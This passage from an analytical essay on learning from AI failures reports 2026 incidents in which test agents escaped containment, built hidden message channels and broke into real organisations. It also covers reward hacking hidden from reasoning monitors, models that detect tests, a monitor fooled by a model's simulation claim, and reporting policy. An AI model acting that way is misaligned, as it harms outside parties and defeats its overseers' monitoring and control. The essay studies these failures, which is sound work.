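Researchers can also make tests more realistic by basing them on records of how people use models. Hubinger recommends this but expects models to eventually detect these tests too, because the records come from the past and differ from present use. Until then, the tests could still reveal problems.

### When a correction hides the fault

Developers could learn from a visible fault and still train a model only to stop showing it. This seems to have happened in a training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The fault was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning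 too.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% as training went on, but according to a passage of the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning might therefore have thought that the penalty was working.

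If 26% more signs meant 26% more shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly fourfold. In a similar Google run, where the reasoning was hidden from the process that gave the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level. This suggests that the penalty, and not just further training, taught the model to mention shortcuts less often.

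The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) use it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The company learned something from a harmless failure, which is what Barak hopes for. It could do so because it had the solutions as evidence as well as the reasoning. If nobody had been able to check the work, the reasoning might have been the only evidence.

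This can happen without the model having a secret plan, because training rewards whatever improves the score, and silence can improve it as well as honesty can. In the discussion of Barak's essay, someone who had co-written a paper on how AIs conceal their aims predicted that developers would see observed misbehaviour fall to zero and take this for progress. Companies would also have commercial reasons to train away any fault that customers noticed, even if the companies hadn't found its cause.

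Some visible faults become harder to produce. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long expert testers took to find "universal jailbreaks", ways to get round all of a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This is real progress on a fault that testers can reproduce at will, but it is weaker evidence of progress on faults that appear only when a model detects no sign that it is being watched.

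### The time that learning takes

Even a lesson that would apply to the next system is useless if it arrives after that system is in use. Barak cites measurements by the research group METR, which tracks how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a person, before AI usually fails at it. In 2025 he put the growth at roughly fourfold a year. If a society takes $L$ years to turn a failure into a new practice, then by the time the practice takes effect, AI can do tasks

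$$4^{L}$$

times as long as when the failure occurred.

If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold in about two years, the time between the second Comet crash and the British rule that followed. It would grow eightfold in the 18 months between the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first prediction of damage to the ozone layer, which is far too long to extrapolate this growth rate meaningfully. Task length does not directly measure danger, and some lessons will apply to systems of any ability. But rules based on one generation of AI may take effect several generations later.

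Developers can change their own training much faster than governments can change laws, but they can still fall behind. In May 2026, UK AISI published a forecast of how AI could become harder to oversee. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor thought people could still usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaved, but that this might become harder.

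AI can also speed up safety research. If it helped researchers find and fix faults as much as it helped them build stronger models, they might still learn as much from each generation of models despite the faster progress. Hubinger supports using AI this way, but warns that people would have to align the AI researcher first and know which problems to give it. He adds that a race between companies might leave too little time for it to solve them. Faster research wouldn't shorten some work, such as watching how a system behaves over a year of real use.

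Slower progress would help, though nobody knows how much. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay that claims AI is extremely dangerous, a reader argued that three years of work on systems near the human level would make it much harder to judge whether AI would take over. Three years could allow several cycles of failure and correction, if the failures were visible and companies were willing to wait for the results.

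### What evidence would favour each side?

A series of failed attempts by AIs to escape control, each somewhat more serious than the last, would support Barak's view that warnings arrive before a catastrophe. One of his critics agreed that several attempts to take over a company's data centre, all caught in time, would give people several chances to learn, but did not expect to see such attempts. These incidents would suggest that alignment was going badly, but also that people would have a chance to learn from mistakes. Incidents alone would not settle the question, because developers would also have to show that they had fixed the causes.

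As a stricter test, researchers could write down, before training a new model, how they expect it to behave and which of their existing methods will work on it unchanged. If their predictions were right for several generations in a row, including about new kinds of work, that would be good evidence that lessons carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. If they had to invent new corrections after seeing each model, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view, even if every model looked safe in the end.

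Researchers can also plant hidden aims in models and ask other teams to find them. The researchers then know the right answer, which they don't when they test an ordinary model, but planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if teams found fewer of the planted aims as models became more capable, or if ordinary use kept revealing faults that earlier tests had missed. Barak's case would be stronger if teams kept finding the aims and models behaved the same whether or not they identified a situation as a likely test.

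The absence of visible misbehaviour is the hardest result to interpret, because developers would see it if alignment were working and also if models had learned to hide their misbehaviour. Barak complained that his opponents treat all present evidence as coming from Before, so that nothing could change their minds. When he asked what would, one reader named a failure rate close to zero on safety tasks that current models are capable of doing properly, and a complete understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, works inside. The reader added that even these would probably not change their overall view, though they would make the hopeful case more plausible.

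## Are AI developers and governments learning from AI incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that AI systems they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. Nobody was reported hurt, and the developers could still stop the systems, so people had a chance to learn from small failures before a large one. To learn from them, people had to notice each incident, tell those who could act on it, find the cause and change what developers do.

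### The incidents

All the systems were *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The most serious case began at OpenAI, whose agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In July they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work separately had found ways to leave one another messages, and then divided up the work.

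On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and in September it reported a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

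Anthropic disclosed some stranger cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

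### Who noticed, and how late?

Developers were slow to notice what their own systems had done:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to the police | July | Late September | About 2 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | About 7 months |

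Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and said publicly the next day that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had its first warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and some agents reaching the internet. On 5 July security staff began responding to an outage the agents had caused. They closed the weakness they had found and, as a side effect, wiped the agents' messages. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the channel and got back onto the internet. As at Davis-Besse, some staff had seen the danger, but the people in charge of the response had not heard about it.

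OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the software during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. Even so, the main problem seems to have been where OpenAI used its monitoring, which is easier to fix than having no way to detect the behaviour.

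Anthropic found its first three cases by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs. That search missed some runs that also had internet access. The company came across the fourth case only while gathering records for METR's planned investigation of the first three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

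This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search was. A search that missed half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The false tip also shows that incidents can go unnoticed. A model sent it in July, but Anthropic detected it only after publishing the results of the large search.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the rest to August. If someone had spotted the first one, Anthropic would have had about three months to prevent the others.

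### Who had to be told?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, points out that the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government testers and the organisations that agents had broken into. None of them became public through mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions already required developers to report some incidents.

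California was one of them, but its officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. The state's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in caused no deaths or injuries, so it did not fit the first category, and officials evidently did not think it fitted the others. A law written this way will collect reports of disasters and a few alarming kinds of deception, but it will miss many of the smaller failures that people could learn from safely.

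OpenAI did notify the European Union, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models.

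The American government became more active after Anthropic reported incidents that involved government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). In October a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Soon afterwards three federal agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance uses the administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence". It covers agents that developers are training and testing now, not only a future AI that surpasses all humans.

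The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. The definition applies even if the agent affects nobody outside the company. It excludes cases where an outsider caused the misbehavior by tricking or sabotaging the agent. A control *near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

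These definitions are much broader than California's threshold. Under them, what OpenAI's team saw in May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, would probably have counted as a control incident or at least a near miss. But definitions in voluntary guidance help only if a company's staff recognise such an event and choose to report it.

### Explanations that changed

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Someone had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models appeared to have attacked real organisations because they believed they were in a simulation. In September the company withdrew part of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on their written reasoning.

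Anthropic tested the explanation by restarting a model from a chosen point in an incident, changing the evidence in front of it and watching what it did next. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the outside systems' responses without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it had been reckless about the consequences.

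In another case, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the incident from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Someone who knew only about the original run could have concluded that the model would stop in time, much as participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments gave the lucky manager credit for a good outcome.

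The correction matters because the two explanations need different fixes. If the only fault was a misconfiguration, better isolation would be enough, and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents. But a reckless model remains dangerous wherever it has legitimate access to the internet, as it did in the British test. Anthropic looked in the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

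OpenAI found that its agents' persistence on tasks they had little hope of solving contributed to the incident. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked. Earlier training had also rewarded some complex cheating. OpenAI is now training its models to say when a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop.

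It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. This makes ordinary users less likely to see such behaviour. It also means that much of the safety came from protections around the model, which the company had left off during the test.

Outsiders checked some of this work. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own report on the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks. Both companies chose to cooperate, whereas American law gives crash investigators access whether or not the airline agrees.

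### What changed afterwards

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. Eight days later, it said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

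On 20 September, less than four weeks after publishing its report, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The first repairs had evidently left a gap, as de Havilland's repairs to the Comet did after the Elba crash. But the breach that revealed OpenAI's gap was limited, and the company responded more broadly than in July, when it fixed one weakness and resumed testing within days.

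In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out OpenAI's further measures. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for holes. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. The fast shutdown helps only after someone gives the order, so it would have saved little time in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in.

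Anthropic hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added a test that resembles the incidents, in which the task has no permitted solution. It also ran its monitoring software on the old records. One new system, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Tools that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

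Some of the federal guidance also closely matches what went wrong. It advises developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels and to state clearly what a task permits. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cases had stated this clearly. The guidance also advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to check and strengthen containment before restarting after an incident. The agencies published it about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, much sooner than Britain introduced its fatigue rule after the Comet crashes. Unlike the British rule, the guidance is voluntary.

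GovAI wants governments to go further. Its seven recommendations address different weaknesses that the incidents exposed:

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI staff saw early signs in May |
| Cover training, tests and internal use | The break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Outside investigators depended on the companies' consent |
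| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic needed old records to find a case from January |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies that disclosed incidents exposed themselves to legal action |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within days of a repair |

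The fourth and fifth are easy to overlook, but the others depend on them. Investigators can't establish what an agent did if nobody knows whose it was or if the records are gone.

### Have the repairs worked?

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures, which come from tests in a deliberately weakened environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. Anthropic's earlier imitation of the Mythos 5 incident had shown a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

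Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In the worst case, it would have behaved as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it did not suspect a test, and perfectly whenever it did. For this alone to explain the fall, it would have to suspect a test in $1-3.1/39$, or 92%, of the scenarios. That is possible, since an early version of Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the British trials.

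A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would outside a test, because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's imitation of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such suspicion makes the improvement hard to measure, but it does not show that the improvement is illusory.

It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed to the improvement. Biased reasoning had been declining across Anthropic's released models, and Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so its successors might have improved anyway. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which is better evidence that a particular change helped. For now, most of the evidence that developers have learned how to prevent these failures comes from tests. Developers have also stopped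 certain practices, which is the evidence that they have learned to take the failures seriously.

Counting AI incidents does not show whether developers and governments are learning from them, just as counting pilots' reports does not show how safe flying is. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the largest survey of responses to AI failures, classifies the responses but does not measure whether they worked. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, using one news article per entry, and had a language model classify the responses described in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, included at least one response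 from these new categories.

Popchanovska and colleagues point out that denial can delay the feedback that courts, regulators and the public need. But their data on each response come only from news reports, so a company that announced a repair and never made it would look the same as one that fixed the problem.

### Learning or drifting?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the process that Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four causes: pressure to deliver, reassurance from past success, structural secrecy and the weakening of independent oversight. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each model release without a disaster makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. The companies also write most of the standards they must meet and run many of the tests themselves.

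Some of what happened in 2026 fits this pattern. Information about the agents' messages did not reach the people who handled the July outage at OpenAI. Anthropic says the 2026 incidents were more severe but not a new kind of misalignment, and its reports on earlier models had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. One model had talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' passwords and other credentials. NASA's engineers had also seen smaller versions of the damage that later destroyed *Challenger*. Publishing such findings is better than hiding them, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will treat them as a reason to stop.

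Other evidence suggests that developers are learning. OpenAI halted valuable work twice, and Anthropic publicly corrected its own explanation, to its disadvantage. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of normalisation, and that organisations adapting under difficult conditions would also be expected to lose safety researchers and revise their safety policies. They add that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA did, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

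They propose that researchers distinguish learning from drift by tracking how each company's safety policies change from version to version and comparing those changes with outside events. If a company is learning, its rules should change when new safety information appears, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, its rules should loosen when a competitor gains ground. OpenAI's changes in August followed safety information, so they count as learning by this standard. But OpenAI made them under intense public attention, as NASA did with its reforms after *Challenger*. A fairer test would be whether the company keeps its slower procedures when a rival is about to overtake it.

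*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) rejects the focus on existential risk from hypothetical future AI and argues that developers have yet to learn the ordinary lessons of disasters such as Bhopal and *Challenger*. One lesson, also found in the work of Leveson and colleagues, is that testing each part of a system is not enough. OpenAI had tested the closed environment that its agents escaped from, but the agents got out by combining several unknown weaknesses, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning at the time.

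Incident reports may also miss failures in which no agent breaks a rule. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn of plausible mistakes that pass through an organisation's normal routine before anyone sees them as a hazard. US forces reportedly almost boarded a Chinese ship because of an AI-written report, which could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers. If the AI was only doing a requested task badly, this would not be a control incident under the federal definition, and a register that recorded only escapes and break-ins would omit it.

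### What candour costs

A candid report explains what failed, when staff knew about it and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that these details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. The law on break-ins by AI agents is unclear. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also thought OpenAI's first announcement was mainly publicity; a company can disclose an incident in a way that makes its technology look impressive.

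Hugging Face's chief executive wanted more than that announcement and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes similar pressure from others in the industry. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after acknowledging its role. Some delay was reasonable, because early explanations can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. Publishing every weakness immediately could also help attackers copy the method. A company could avoid both problems by quickly sending other developers a short, confidential warning and publishing a fuller account later.

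The leading companies already have a way to share some warnings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but found few details about how they were using it. The Forum argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that the right people needed timely information about risks such as loss of control. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages that same month. Competitors have a reason to share warnings about dangers that threaten them all, but a detailed report may reveal how a company trains its models or how capable an unreleased model is.

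American pilots began to report their mistakes once NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports. AI developers don't yet have such an arrangement. The federal guidance sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST cannot fine anyone, but reporting to it would not protect a company from a lawsuit or from another regulator. GovAI's proposed legal protection would help, though governments would have to limit it so that a company could not escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first. NIST is still revising its advice. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST notice from November, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and users for further work.

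The European Commission had some reason to take a tougher approach after finding the voluntary disclosures inadequate. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to people cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Fines might lead other developers to test more carefully, or they might make them more guarded about what they admit.

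The EU's AI Act may not apply to these break-ins. It exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers agents that escape from a test, as Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have strong powers over AI products but little control over the tests in which the break-ins happened.
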